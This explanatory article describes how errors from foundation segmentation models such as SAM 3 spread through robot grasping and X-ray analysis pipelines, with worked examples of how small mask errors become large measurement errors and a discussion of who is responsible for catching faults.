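# Foundation segmentation models as parts of larger systems: how errors spread and who is responsible

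## What a segmentation model does inside a larger system

Image segmentation divides an image into regions that belong to separate objects or materials. A segmentation program takes in a photograph, a microscope image or a medical scan and returns masks, each of which is the set of pixels the program assigns to one object. Doctors use masks to outline tumours and organs, factories use them to find defects, and robots use them to distinguish objects in a bin. For most of the field's history, teams had to train a new model on labelled images for each kind of object, such as weeds or cell nuclei.

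A foundation segmentation model is a general-purpose model that outlines objects in many kinds of image and that people reuse or adapt for particular tasks. A prominent example is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Mintun, Ravi and colleagues introduced in *Segment Anything* (2023). They trained it on 11 million photographs with 1.1 billion masks, tested it on 23 other image collections, and released it for anyone to download.

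Few users want only a mask, so it usually goes to another program, which measures it, counts it or plans a movement around it. Engineers call a chain of programs in which each one works on the previous one's output a pipeline. Mintun and colleagues intended SAM to be used this way from the start. In their examples, a cat detector gives SAM boxes that show which area to segment, a wearable device gives it the points where the wearer is looking, and a 3D reconstruction program uses the finished mask.

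### From an image and a prompt to a mask

SAM works from a prompt, an input that specifies what to outline. For the 2023 model, the prompt is normally a point on the object, a box around it or a rough mask. *An unsupervised approach towards promptable defect segmentation in laser-based additive manufacturing* (2023), for instance, uses points to pick out defects in laser-based 3D printing.

Software first rescales the image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A photograph 4,950 pixels long shrinks almost fivefold, so a crack four pixels wide ends up less than one pixel wide. The image then passes through the image encoder, a neural network that is the first and largest part of the model. The encoder cuts the image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch, taking the other patches into account. Its output is a grid of numerical features called an embedding. The encoder needs to run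 only once per image, however many objects the user wants outlined.

A much smaller prompt encoder also turns the point or box into numbers, adding a code for its position to a learned code for its type. The mask decoder then combines the prompt and image features to compute the probability that each location belongs to the object. Locations with a probability above a threshold form the mask. Once the image embedding was ready, the prompt encoder and mask decoder took about 50 milliseconds in a web browser.

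*SurgicalSAM* (2023), a paper on outlining surgical instruments, has the path in three short formulas. Without the extra learned inputs to the decoder, they are:

$$F = E_I(I), \qquad T = E_P(P), \qquad M = D_M(F, T)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $P$ the prompt, $E_I$ and $E_P$ the two encoders, $D_M$ the decoder and $M$ the mask. The image enters only through $E_I$, so if that encoder loses a detail, no point or box can restore it. *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025), a survey of later variants, treats this arrangement as the basis for many of them.

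Prompts can be ambiguous. A click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, and an early design with a single output tended to average the two. Mintun and colleagues therefore had the decoder produce three masks, which often correspond to a whole object, a part and a smaller part. Each mask comes with a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of how well the mask overlaps the correct one. The correct mask isn't available in operation, so the score goes unchecked unless someone adds a way to check it.

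They also trained SAM to return a valid mask for any prompt, meaning a reasonable outline of at least one object that the prompt could refer to. They wanted a "reliable interface" between SAM and other programs. It is reliable in the narrow sense that the next program always receives a mask in the format it accepts. That mask may still show the shirt when the pipeline needed the person. Older semantic segmentation gives every pixel a category, but SAM's mask is "label-free", as *SAM Meets UAP* (2023) puts it.

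### Scoring a mask

Researchers score a mask by comparing it with a reference mask, which they treat as correct and which a person has usually drawn or approved. Two common scores both run from 0 to 1. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels the two masks share, divided by the number in at least one of them. Dice is twice the number of shared pixels, divided by the sum of the two masks' pixel counts.

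$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If two masks of 100 pixels each share 80 pixels, they cover 120 pixels in total, so their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. Their Dice score is 160/200, or 0.80. Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1. A reader who compares a Dice score from one paper with an IoU from another can therefore mistake identical masks for better and worse ones.

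Neither score shows where the wrong pixels are. They may form a thin rim around the object or a missing lump at one end, and the difference matters a lot for a gripper. The same boundary error also lowers IoU more for small objects. Removing one pixel from every side of a 100-by-100 square gives an IoU of 0.96, while doing the same to a 10-by-10 square gives 0.64. The reference mask is also a human judgment, and Mintun and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 85 to 91% IoU between human annotators.

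### From one object to every object of a kind

In 2024, SAM 2 extended the method to video. It stores features from earlier frames in a memory and uses them to follow an object the user has marked. SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, November 2025) also accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", or an example of the object boxed in the image, and returns a separate mask for every matching object. SAM 3.1 followed on 27 March 2026 and tracks up to 16 objects in one pass. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) reports that this doubles the speed on videos with a medium number of objects, from 16 to 32 frames per second on one H100 chip. Meta calls SAM 3.1 a drop-in replacement, but its accuracy score fell from 36.3 to 34.3 on one public video benchmark (LVVIS) and rose from 60.5 to 61.5 on another (OVIS).

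A phrase changes the task more than it may seem to. Someone who clicks on an apple has already found the apple. Someone who types "ripe apple" has not, and there may be none in the picture, so the model has to settle whether the thing is there at all before an outline makes sense. Carion and colleagues split the calculation in two:

$$p(\text{candidate matches phrase}) = p(\text{match} \mid \text{phrase present}) \times p(\text{phrase present})$$

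One part of the network, the presence head, looks at the whole image and estimates whether the object named in the prompt is there. Each candidate object then gets its own score for how well it matches the prompt, and the two scores are multiplied. A candidate with a match score of 0.9 in an image with a presence score of 0.3 gets 0.27, which is below the cut-off of 0.5 that the developers use in their main evaluation, so the user sees no mask. In a trial, adding the presence head raised agreement on whether the object was there from 0.77 to 0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered the score for locating objects from 65.4 to 63.4 out of 100. On the same agreement scale, human annotators reach 0.94 and the SAM 3 model 0.82. Phrase prompts therefore introduce two errors that a well-placed click rules out: masking an object that is absent and returning no mask for one that is present.

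For a point or box on a single image, Carion and colleagues set the presence score to 1, because the target "is known to be present". That is sensible when a person clicks, but when a detector in a pipeline draws the box, the target may be absent. The model can then return a mask for a box around an empty patch of conveyor belt.

*The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) argues that experience with SAM 2 does not carry over to SAM 3, because the task has changed from locating an object to identifying it. This is persuasive when the prompt is a phrase, but SAM 3 also still accepts points and boxes, and with those prompts the two models perform similarly. Over 37 datasets, the mean IoU after one click was 66.1 for SAM 3 and 66.4 for SAM 2.1, and after five clicks it was 85.1 and 84.3.

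### The limits its developers state

Carion and colleagues put SAM 3 at 74% of estimated human performance on their own benchmark for phrase prompts (54.1 against 72.8 on a score that combines recognition and location). Their paper also lists where the model falls short:

- Without further training it struggles with fine-grained concepts outside its training data, such as aircraft types and medical terms, and especially in unusual kinds of image such as thermal pictures.
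- It handles simple noun phrases with one or two attributes. Longer descriptions need a language model on top, which breaks them into simple phrases.
- Its behaviour is undefined when prompts conflict, for instance when a user types "fish" and then boxes only a tail, and for subjective phrases such as "magnificent painting".
- In video, it processes each object separately, so the cost grows with the number of objects and the model has no shared information with which to tell lookalikes apart. SAM 3.1 addresses this one with a memory that the objects share.
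- A user who wants to correct one object without disturbing the others has to switch the model from one mode to another.

The developers note that a segmentation model generalises better when it outlines an unfamiliar object someone has pointed out than when it has to recognise the object by name. Pointing to a structure on a scan may therefore work where using the medical term fails.

The list is mostly about finding and naming things. The plainest statement about the quality of outlines is older. Mintun and colleagues wrote that the 2023 model can miss fine structures, sometimes adds small disconnected pieces that are not there, and produces less crisp edges than slower methods. SAM 3's model card, the summary sheet that accompanies a release, describes the model as primarily for research, recommends further training for niche fields, and leaves users to evaluate safety for their own use.

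### Three ways of building with the model

The simplest way to use a segmentation model in a larger system is to leave it unchanged. A builder downloads the checkpoint, the file of trained weights, and supplies prompts from a person or another program. Mintun and colleagues, who developed SAM, prompted it with boxes from an object detector called ViTDet. SAM's masks scored 46.5 out of 100 on the standard COCO test set, against 51.0 for the detector's own masks, and 44.7 against 46.6 on another set, LVIS. Human raters nevertheless preferred SAM's outlines on LVIS. The developers suspect that the detector, having trained on those datasets, had learned the particular style of their reference masks, which in LVIS are simple polygons without holes. If so, the detector scored higher partly because it imitated the annotators.

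Builders with specialised images often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on data for a particular task. They may change all the weights or only a small added part, called an adapter. *Zero-Shot Digital Rock Image Segmentation with a Fine-Tuned Segment Anything Model* (2023) is an example from geology. For SAM 3, Carion and colleagues measured how much a little fine-tuning helps a model find objects, scoring boxes and not masks. Ten-shot training raised the score from 15.2 to 36.5 on RF100-VL, a collection that includes many specialised fields, and from 61.0 to 71.8 on a collection closer to everyday images. The gain was larger on RF100-VL, where the original model was weaker, but the fine-tuned model still scored far lower there.

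The model can also draw training labels, which are example masks that another model learns from. Meta, Conservation X Labs and Osa Conservation used SAM 3 to help build SA-FARI, a dataset that anyone may train on. It holds over 10,000 camera-trap videos of more than 100 species, with a mask for every animal in every frame. SAM's own training masks were made in a similar way. An early version helped people draw them and later versions worked alone, so 99.1% of the 1.1 billion masks are fully automatic. SAM 3's developers also used AI models to propose and check many of their labels. In SAM 3's benchmark, SAM 2 drew some of the reference masks from boxes, so a high score on those masks partly measures agreement with the previous model.

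### Two routes for trouble

*SAM Meets UAP* compresses the whole operation into one formula:

$$y = \text{SAM}(x, p; \theta)$$

A segmentation model with weights $\theta$ takes an image $x$ and a prompt $p$ and produces a mask $y$. The next program in the pipeline receives $y$, and people who fine-tune the model receive $\theta$, so a fault in either can spread.

Error propagation occurs when a wrong mask is passed to later stages, where the error may shrink, grow or change in kind. A ragged edge does not affect a program that only counts objects, but if a program computes a sphere's volume from its outline, a radius 5% too large makes the volume almost 16% too large. If a mask covers two touching parcels as one, a robot receives a single object centred where they meet, and the pixel error becomes an error in where to grip. The error can also start before SAM, when a detector draws its box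 around the wrong object. Mintun and colleagues found little difference in how well SAM outlined people of different groups, but acknowledged that "biases may arise when SAM is used as a component in larger systems".

A flaw in $\theta$, by contrast, becomes an inherited weakness if it survives in the models that others fine-tune from the checkpoint. An adapter leaves all the original weights in place, so the flaw could plausibly survive, though experiments are needed to show how often it does. Because many products can start from one checkpoint, the same kind of image might cause several of them to fail at once, including products from unrelated companies. Components within a single model can also share a source of error. SAM 3's detector and video tracker use the same image encoder, which the developers froze before training the tracker, so the tracker is a poor independent check on anything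 the encoder misses.

Errors in a segmentation model can reach a larger system through its masks or its weights. A wrong mask appears on a single image, where someone can check it, but a weakness in the weights stays hidden until an input exposes it. A wrong mask that is used as a training label can also help shape the weights of the next model.

### Who can see what, and who can change it

Three parties divide the work, and the division decides who could notice a fault and who could repair it.

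The model developer, which for SAM is Meta, trains and releases the model. Its staff know the training data, the labelling rules and the failed experiments, and they can retrain the model or publish a new checkpoint. But they mostly can't see how the model is used. Anyone who downloads the weights of Meta's *SAM 3.1* from its official page must agree to share contact information, so Meta learns who has the file but very little about the system it will become part of.

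The integrator builds the model into a product or system. It chooses the source of the prompts, the thresholds, which of the three candidate masks to keep, whether to fine-tune, and what happens when the confidence score is low. It can test the whole pipeline on images from the intended setting. It has the weights, but it cannot tell by inspecting hundreds of millions of numbers what the model will do with an unfamiliar image, and it has no say in how the developer trained the model.

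The deployer is the organization that uses the finished system, such as a hospital, factory or laboratory. Its staff see the real images and consequences. They can change the lighting, camera or scanner settings, overrule a result, or switch the system off. They can see the mask only if the integrator chose to display it, and they often do not know which checkpoint the system uses.

One company can hold all three positions, as Meta does with View in Room, a Facebook Marketplace feature that uses SAM 3 to help show shoppers a lamp or table in their own home. Employees who see a bad outline can then talk directly to the people who trained the model. In most other uses, knowledge about an error is split between organisations. A technician may see that a measurement looks odd, but the integrator holds any record of the prompt and threshold behind it, and Meta may never hear of the case.

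## Robot grasping: errors from detector to mask to movement

A warehouse robot may have to pick up an object that none of its software was trained on. One common design splits the job into four stages. A detector draws a box around the object, SAM turns the box into a mask, a pose estimator works out the object's position and orientation, and a planner moves the arm.

### From a phrase to a grip

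Grounded SAM is a widely used way to join the first two stages. It connects SAM to Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. A user types "blue mug", the detector returns boxes with confidence scores, the software discards those below a threshold, and SAM outlines one object in each remaining box. SAM never receives the phrase, so it cannot reject a box that contains a bowl instead of a mug.

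Some pipelines segment the image first and identify the target afterward. In CNOS, a common baseline, SAM or a faster substitute called FastSAM outlines everything in the image. CNOS then compares each region with pictures rendered from the target's 3D model. A wrong match has the same effect as a wrong box in Grounded SAM.

The output of the pose estimator is a 6D pose, which has three numbers for position and three for orientation. Written as a rotation $R$ and a shift $t$, it converts any point on the object's 3D model into the camera's coordinates:

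$$x_{\text{camera}} = R\,x_{\text{object}} + t$$

An engineer who has marked a grip point on the model can use this formula to find where the gripper should close.

The mask determines which pixels and depth measurements count as the object. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) describes how FreeZeV2.1, the most accurate entry in that competition, gets from mask to pose. It matches visual and geometric features inside the mask to features on the object's 3D model, searches for a rotation and shift that many of the matches agree on, and then adjusts this pose until the model's surface lies on the measured depth points. In this competition, an "unseen" object is one the networks did not train on, but the software still receives its 3D model and has up to five minutes on one graphics chip to prepare.

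### What typical errors do

If the detector misses an object, later stages receive no input for it and the arm never moves towards it. The miss does little harm if a person clears the leftover objects, and more if the control program reports the bin as empty.

A box around the wrong object is worse than no box, because the later steps still run and the pose estimator may try to fit the 3D model of a mug to a stapler. *Open-vocabulary object 6D pose estimation* (2023), which introduced the Oryon system, treats choosing the wrong object as an automatic failure. Smaller errors in the outline do less harm. The paper reports that a mask that misses part of the object or includes some background can still leave enough correct matches to compute a pose.

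The effect of a bad outline therefore depends on how the next program uses it. Suppose a box is 20 cm long and the mask leaves out the last 6 cm. A simple gripper that aims for the centre of the mask will close 3 cm from the centre of the box, which may tilt when lifted. A pose estimator with a 3D model of the box doesn't rely on the mask's centre, so it may still locate the box correctly from the remaining 14 cm.

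If the mask merges two objects, the simple gripper aims at the seam between them. A pose estimator can ignore the neighbour's points if enough of the other points fit a single pose. This is harder when the two objects are identical, since points on both fit the model.

Errors in the pose then become errors in distance. If the estimated orientation is wrong by 10 degrees, a handle 20 cm from the model's centre of rotation ends up about 3.5 cm from where the robot expects it. The same error hardly matters for a suction cup aimed near the centre.

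### How much the mask depends on the box

Researchers usually test box prompts with a tight box, the smallest rectangle that contains the reference mask, perhaps with a small random shift, but people draw looser boxes. In *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the mask. They chose 500 images from ten datasets, seven of everyday scenes and three of medical scans, and recruited 2,500 people on a crowdsourcing site. Each participant viewed an image for three seconds, saw only the target object for another three seconds, then drew a box around it on the full image from memory. They collected 50 boxes per image, half drawn on phones and half on desktop computers.

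On the seven datasets of everyday scenes, the largest version of the 2023 SAM (ViT-H) had a mean IoU of 85.4 out of 100 with tight boxes. It scored 81.4 with boxes people drew on phones and 81.9 with boxes they drew on desktops. Ordinary imprecision thus lowered the score by about four points on average, but results for a single object varied more, with a spread between users of about 15 points across the models and datasets.

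More accurate boxes would not necessarily solve the problem. Moskalenko and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how closely a box matched the tight bounding box and the quality of the resulting mask. When they tried every box size around the centre of selected objects, they found pairs of boxes that differed by one pixel but produced very different masks. An integrator therefore can't tell how good SAM's masks will be from the accuracy of the detector's boxes alone.

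Fifty people cover few of the possible boxes, so the researchers also searched for the best and worst ones. They left the image and the model unchanged and adjusted the box in 50 small steps, using the model's gradients to find the direction that would lower the mask's score. To keep the box realistic, they penalised distances from the tight box that were rare among human participants. In simplified form, the search for a bad box minimises

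$$\text{Dice}(M_b, M^*) - 0.1 \log p\big(d(b, b^*)\big)$$

Here $M_b$ is the mask SAM returns for box $b$, $M^*$ is the reference mask, and $b^*$ is the tight box. The distance $d$ measures how far apart the boxes are in overlap, position and shape, and $p$ is how common that distance was among the human boxes. The search for the best box reverses the Dice term.

SAM ViT-H averaged 80.5 with tight boxes, 63.3 with the worst boxes and 84.8 with the best across all ten datasets. The tight-box score is lower than the 85.4 above mainly because this average includes the medical scans. The largest version of SAM 2.1 averaged 83.7 with tight boxes but only 46.6 with the worst ones. A team that compared the two models only on tight boxes would therefore choose the one whose score drops more with the worst boxes. One dataset's scores for SAM 2.1 differ between two tables in the paper, but this changes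 the model's averages by only about 0.3 points.

The worst-case figures do not predict how a working robot will perform, because the search looks for rare failures. Its penalty measures only how far a box is from the tight one, not whether anyone would misplace it in that direction. None of the boxes came from a detector, and detectors make their own kinds of errors, such as drawing one box around two touching objects. The four-point loss with human boxes is probably a better guide to ordinary imprecision, though it was measured on photographs of everyday scenes, not robot bins. Imprecise prompts also affect 3D medical images, and attackers can deliberately make Grounded SAM fail, but a robot can end up with a bad mask from an ordinary image without any attack.

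### Finding the stage that costs the most

A lower IoU does not translate directly into failed grasps. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the objects in a bin, SAM produces a usable mask for 90% of those, and the robot successfully grasps 95% of the objects with a usable mask:

$$0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.7695$$

The robot picks up about 77 objects out of 100. The detector misses 10, another 9 have unusable masks, and the grasp fails on 4.

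Engineers can measure how much one stage's errors affect the final result by replacing that stage's output with the correct answer and leaving the other stages unchanged, a method called oracle substitution. In the example, replacing SAM's masks with reference masks raises success from 77% to 85.5% (0.90 × 1 × 0.95). The method requires images labelled with the correct answers.

Adding up the gains from testing each stage separately does not give the gain from fixing all of them. In the example, perfect detection and perfect masks each add 8.55 percentage points and perfect grasping adds 4.05, for a total of 21.15. Fixing all three adds 23.05, because the extra objects that get through one stage also benefit from improvements to the next.

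The difference can be larger when the errors are related. The 10 objects that the detector missed may be half buried, and SAM may segment them poorly too. If it can outline only 5 of them, a perfect detector raises success to 81.7%, less than the 85.5% that simple multiplication gives. A later stage may also already correct some errors. If a depth check corrects half of the bad masks, success starts at 81.2%, and perfect masks add only 4.3 points.

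Published results differ on how much the masks matter. *MR6D* (2025), a benchmark for mobile robots, reports that segmentation quality still influences pose estimates. But *High-resolution open-vocabulary object 6D pose estimation* (2024) includes an oracle test of a method called ObjectMatch. Using correct boxes and masks raised the mask IoU from 73 to 100, but the average pose score fell from 12.2 to 11.7 out of 100 because the pose estimator was too weak to benefit. An engineer who ran only this test might conclude that masks don't matter, and would have to repeat it after installing a better pose estimator.

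### Is detection the main bottleneck?

The largest body of evidence on these pipelines comes from the BOP Challenge, a public competition in object pose estimation that began in 2017. Since 2022 its organisers have scored detection and segmentation separately from pose. *BOP Challenge 2023 on Detection, Segmentation and Pose Estimation* (2024) reports that this gives a better understanding of progress. The organisers also supply default boxes and masks from CNOS so that teams can compare pose estimators on the same input.

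The challenge uses two main scores, both given here out of 100. Average recall (AR) is the share of objects whose estimated pose is close enough to the true one, averaged over several tolerances and error measures. Average precision (AP) also penalises false detections. For boxes, it is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a loose box counts as correct only at the lower thresholds.

In the 2024 challenge, the best detector for unseen objects, MUSE, scored 52.0 AP, 35% below the 79.8 AP of the best detector trained on the target objects. For pose, the best score for unseen objects was only 4% lower, at 82.1 AR compared with 85.6. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that 2D detection was the "primary bottleneck" for unseen objects.

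The organisers' comparison of the two gaps is reasonable evidence that detection has more room to improve. It is weaker evidence that better detection would produce many more correct poses, because they did not test the pose estimators with perfect boxes or masks. Much of the AP that MUSE lost in scoring 52.0 must come from loose boxes and false detections, because one pose method that used its detections reached 81.8 AR, which would be impossible if MUSE had missed nearly half the objects. The challenge also scores boxes around the whole object, including hidden parts, so a detector can lose points over a region that doesn't belong in the mask.

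The same report lists several pose methods with more than one detector, which comes closer to a direct test. The weaker detector in each pair was CNOS, which had a detection score of 42.8 AP.

| Pose method | Pose AR with CNOS | Pose AR with a stronger detector |
|---|---|---|
| Co-op, refining one candidate pose | 73.6 | 75.9 with F3DT2D (50.9 AP) |
| Co-op, refining five candidate poses | 75.2 | 77.1 with F3DT2D (50.9 AP) |
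| FRTPose.v1 | 81.8 | 81.8 with MUSE (52.0 AP) |

Co-op's pose score rose about two points with a detector that scored eight points higher, while FRTPose.v1's did not rise with one that scored more than nine points higher. On ITODD, a set of industrial parts, the detector MUSE scored 50.2 AP and CNOS scored 32.5, but FRTPose.v1's poses were slightly worse with MUSE (71.0) than with CNOS (73.5). FRTPose.v1 trains a small network for each new object and takes around half a minute or more per image, so its pose stage may be making up for poor detections that a faster method could not handle.

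The box score can also fail to reflect differences that affect pose estimation. SAM-6D, another entrant, appears with both SAM and FastSAM as its segmentation model. Its box scores were close, at 44.9 AP with SAM and 44.4 or 47.1 with FastSAM, depending on whether the detector used depth, but its pose scores were further apart, at 70.4 with SAM and 66.2 with FastSAM. This could be because two masks can fit the same box and have quite different outlines, though the report doesn't test this.

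A more recent comparison separates the detector's contribution from that of the pose stage. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *WAPR*, a program that corrects rough pose estimates, and tested it against Co-op with a time limit of one second per image. With Co-op's own detector, WAPR scored 78.1 AR, 2.2 points above Co-op. Switching to the MUSE detector added another 2.5 points, about half of the total improvement. On the harder task where the software isn't told which objects are in the image, the new pose stage added 7.2 AP and the new detector added 2.1.

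The stage that looks like the bottleneck depends partly on the metric. In *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe winning a bin-picking competition in which results varied significantly with the metric. They also found that methods trained on the specific objects did worse than methods trained on other objects, the reverse of what one would expect from the gaps in the BOP report.

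The 2024 report is the newest on BOP's list of publications, but detection remains difficult in later results. BOP (2025) added three datasets of cluttered industrial parts for bin picking. A November 2025 entry on BOP's leaderboard for detecting unseen objects in these datasets scored 57.9 AP.

Finding an object from a description is harder still. In a 2026 challenge using phrases such as "the tool for watering plants", the best model scored 53.7 AP for boxes in the image and 2.6 AP for boxes in 3D space, according to the organizer, R6D's *11th Workshop on Recovering 6D Object Pose* (2026). A single model that goes straight from phrase to 3D location therefore cannot yet replace the separate stages.

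### Stages that catch errors

A pose estimator can learn to tolerate imperfect masks. Wang and colleagues had perfect masks for their synthetic training images, but judged them cleaner than the masks WAPR would receive in use. Instead, they ran SAM on the images, kept the masks with an IoU above 0.5 against the correct one, and chose among them at random. If no mask qualified, WAPR received a blank one. WAPR therefore trained on ragged, partial and missing masks, but not on masks of the wrong object, which the 0.5 cut-off removed. This training offers no obvious protection against wrong-object masks, which Oryon's developers considered an automatic failure.

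WAPR also tests several candidates. In its fast setting, it starts from 12 possible poses, renders the 3D model in each one, and compares the colour, depth and mask with what the camera recorded. After two rounds of corrections, it keeps the best four, corrects those three more times, and selects the highest-scoring one. This can eliminate a bad starting pose, but WAPR cannot recover an object that the detector missed because it makes these comparisons only where there is a box.

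Depth measurements help a great deal in the BOP results, though the benefit varies widely between datasets. With the same detector and five candidate poses, Co-op scored 68.2 AR from colour images alone and 77.1 with depth added. On YCB-V, a set of household objects, the score rose from 69.7 to 89.8, but on T-LESS, which contains industrial parts with little surface texture, it rose only from 68.2 to 69.5. These tests used depth to improve a pose and did not measure how often a depth check would stop a bad grasp.

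FreeZeV2.1 instead took masks from three segmentation methods, estimated a pose with a confidence score for each, and discarded the lower-scoring duplicates. If one method merged two objects and another separated them, the system could keep the pose from the better mask. This took 24.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.8 seconds for the fastest version of Co-op in the table above.

Extra camera angles can reveal an object hidden in the first view, or a gap between two objects that looked like one. R6D reports that multi-view methods clearly outperformed single-view methods on the industrial datasets in 2025. On BOP's leaderboard for industrial objects the software had trained on, one multi-view entry reached 84.1 AP, while a single-view entry reached 70.2. The multi-view entry took 375 seconds per image and the single-view entry took 0.9, and they used different pose methods, so the extra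 views may explain only part of the difference in AP.

A stage meant to correct errors can also add them. When Co-op refined its rough poses using CNOS detections, its score rose from 72.1 to as much as 75.2 AR on the task where the software knows which objects are present. On the task where it doesn't, refinement lowered the score from 66.3 to 65.1 AP with one candidate pose and to 64.4 AP with five. Nguyen and colleagues called this surprising and had no explanation.

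The last safeguard is to try again. A gripper that closes completely has missed its object, and the robot can detect this without a camera. How much a second attempt helps depends on why the first one failed. In the earlier example, if the robot reuses the same image and settings, the detector will miss the same 10 objects and SAM will produce the same 9 bad masks. Only the 4 failed grasps can succeed on the second attempt, which raises the success rate from 77% to about 81%. If the robot takes a new picture from another angle, and the new errors are unrelated to the old ones, the success rate rises to about 95%. The result for real bins is probably somewhere in between, since an object buried under others is hard to see from any angle. The BOP scores don't measure how much retrying helps, because the benchmark ends at pose estimation and doesn't include grasping.

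## X-ray analysis at US national laboratories: small outline errors, large measurement errors

A measurement that a laboratory computes from a wrong mask looks no different from a correct one. This makes the error harder to notice than when a robot grips an object in the wrong place, because the robot often drops the object.

In the SYNAPS-I project, five US national laboratories use AI models to analyse X-ray and neutron images. Berkeley Lab leads the project, which also includes Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC and is part of the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. Berkeley Lab's *How a machine learning pipeline could accelerate innovation* (2026) says the project aims to replace manual segmentation with a tool that works while scientists are still at the instrument. In the same piece, Alex Hexemer, the project's lead contact, said that existing models for everyday images "don't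 work well for scientific data".

### From a scan to a map of vessels

The project's best-documented demonstration is about drought in grapevines. Water moves through a vine in narrow tubes called xylem vessels. As the plant dries out, air enters some of them and blocks the flow. At the Advanced Light Source, Berkeley Lab's X-ray facility, scientists can watch this happen using micro-CT, which combines X-ray images from many angles into a 3D volume. They want to know which vessels still hold water and how much they could carry.

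*AI-Driven Scan-to-Discovery in 20 Minutes* (Chong, Abramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built on two Meta models. SAM 3 outlines individual vessels. DINOv3 was trained to extract visual features from images without human labels. The team added a component that uses those features to classify every pixel as a tissue such as cortex, phloem or xylem, and called the result DINOv3-Seg. The two models run in parallel on the same scan, and another program combines their outputs.

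DINOv3-Seg maps which pixels are xylem, but two touching vessels appear on its map as a single region. SAM 3 can separate them, but it confuses water-filled vessels with phloem fibres, which look similar in the scans. DINOv3-Seg filters out these mistakes by using the wider context of the image.

SAM 3 failed at this task until the team fine-tuned it on their own images. They compared a version trained only to place boxes around vessels with one trained on a combination of goals. The second version generally found more vessels but also produced some false ones. The team preferred it because DINOv3-Seg could remove the false vessels later. As a filter, DINOv3-Seg could not restore vessels that SAM 3 had missed.

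### What the speed-up removes

Meta (2026) announced on 21 July that the pipeline had reduced the time needed for each time step from a month of expert annotation to 15 minutes. In *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads*, an editorial from the Advanced Light Source, Argyriou (2026) compares the same month with about eight minutes of segmentation. Neither explains how the month was estimated.

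The computing times are better documented. Chong and colleagues timed the pipeline on 15 grapevine scans. SAM 3 took an average of 7.2 minutes per scan on 128 graphics chips, and DINOv3-Seg finished sooner on 32 other chips. With data transfer, 3D reconstruction and the final combination, the total comes to a little over nine minutes. Waiting for a free slot on the supercomputer could add to this. With only four chips, SAM 3 needed almost an hour for one scan.

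The speed matters during an experiment. TomoBank's public dataset *Grapevine Petiole* has file names that match those in the timing tests. It contains 14 scans of two drying petioles, the stalks that attach leaves to a vine. Judging by the times in the file names, most scans began about five minutes apart. A scientist could therefore see the vessels from one scan about two scans later and decide whether to continue.

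An expert who outlines vessels by hand inspects each one, and the pipeline removes that inspection. Experts still drew the training masks, and a scientist at the instrument receives the finished 3D map, but Meta describes no step in which a person checks the masks before anyone measures them. DINOv3-Seg provides an automatic check, but the team fine-tuned both it and SAM 3 on their own data. If their annotators tended to draw vessels too wide, both models may have learned to do the same.

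Hand-drawn masks have problems too. Dhanankam and colleagues (2026) note that manual segmentation is slow and subjective, which can add variability to the data. At a month per scan, the 14 public scans would have taken more than a year to annotate by hand. Without automatic masks, researchers would probably have annotated only a few cross-sections of many scans and left the rest unmeasured.

*From Reconstruction to Interpretation* (2026) introduces another segmentation tool for X-ray facilities. It recommends using the tool's automatic masks for quick diagnostics at the instrument, and refining them by hand before measuring when a study needs higher accuracy.

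That requires people who can recognise a bad outline. Argyriou supports the move to AI but warns that as facilities build their knowledge of instruments into automated pipelines, people may lose the understanding they need to correct those pipelines. He recommends training programmes to preserve that understanding.

### What the published scores cover

In the supplement to their preprint, Chong and colleagues report how well DINOv3-Seg labels the pixels of a cross-section, measured by mean IoU, the IoU averaged over all classes. The best version scored 0.82 on six classes, with water-filled and air-filled vessels combined, and 0.80 on seven, with them separated. The drought study needs all seven classes because it depends on telling the two kinds of vessel apart.

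A mean of 0.80 doesn't show how good the vessel masks are, because six classes at 0.90 and one at 0.20 would give the same mean, and the weak class could be the vessels. The supplement lists a score of only 0.06 for SAM 3 with seven classes, without stating whether this was the fine-tuned version. It gives no score for the vessel masks after the program combines the two models' outputs, and no error for vessel width or flow.

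The range of plants is also narrow. TomoBank provides expert masks for 42 cross-sections, all from the two petioles. If the test images came from the same petioles as the training images, the scores show how well the model handles more images of those petioles, but they are little evidence of how it would handle a different grape variety or a woody stem.

### How one pixel becomes a 46% error

Suppose a water vessel appears in cross-section as a circle with a radius of 10 pixels, and a model draws its outline one pixel too far out all the way round. This example is invented, not a SYNAPS-I result.

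The true vessel lies entirely inside the mask, so the overlap is the whole vessel. The vessel's area is proportional to 10², or 100, and the mask's to 11², or 121. The IoU is 100/121, or 0.83, and the Dice score is 200/221, or 0.90. The measured area is 21% too large, even though many readers would consider a mask with these scores good.

The error in flow is larger still. For slow, smooth flow through a round tube, the Hagen–Poiseuille equation gives the volume of water per second:

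$$Q = \frac{\pi r^4}{8\eta}\cdot\frac{\Delta P}{L}$$

Here $r$ is the tube's radius, $\eta$ is the water's viscosity, and $\Delta P$ is the pressure difference over the length $L$. Only the radius comes from the mask, but the equation raises it to the fourth power. If the mask makes the radius 10% too large, the vessel appears able to carry 46% more water than it can, because 1.1⁴ is about 1.46. The same error does not change a count of vessels.

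The same one-pixel error matters more in narrow vessels:

| True radius (pixels) | Dice | IoU | Error in area | Error in flow capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.69 | +44% | +107% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | +21% | +46% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.91 | +10% | +22% |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.95 | +5% | +10% |

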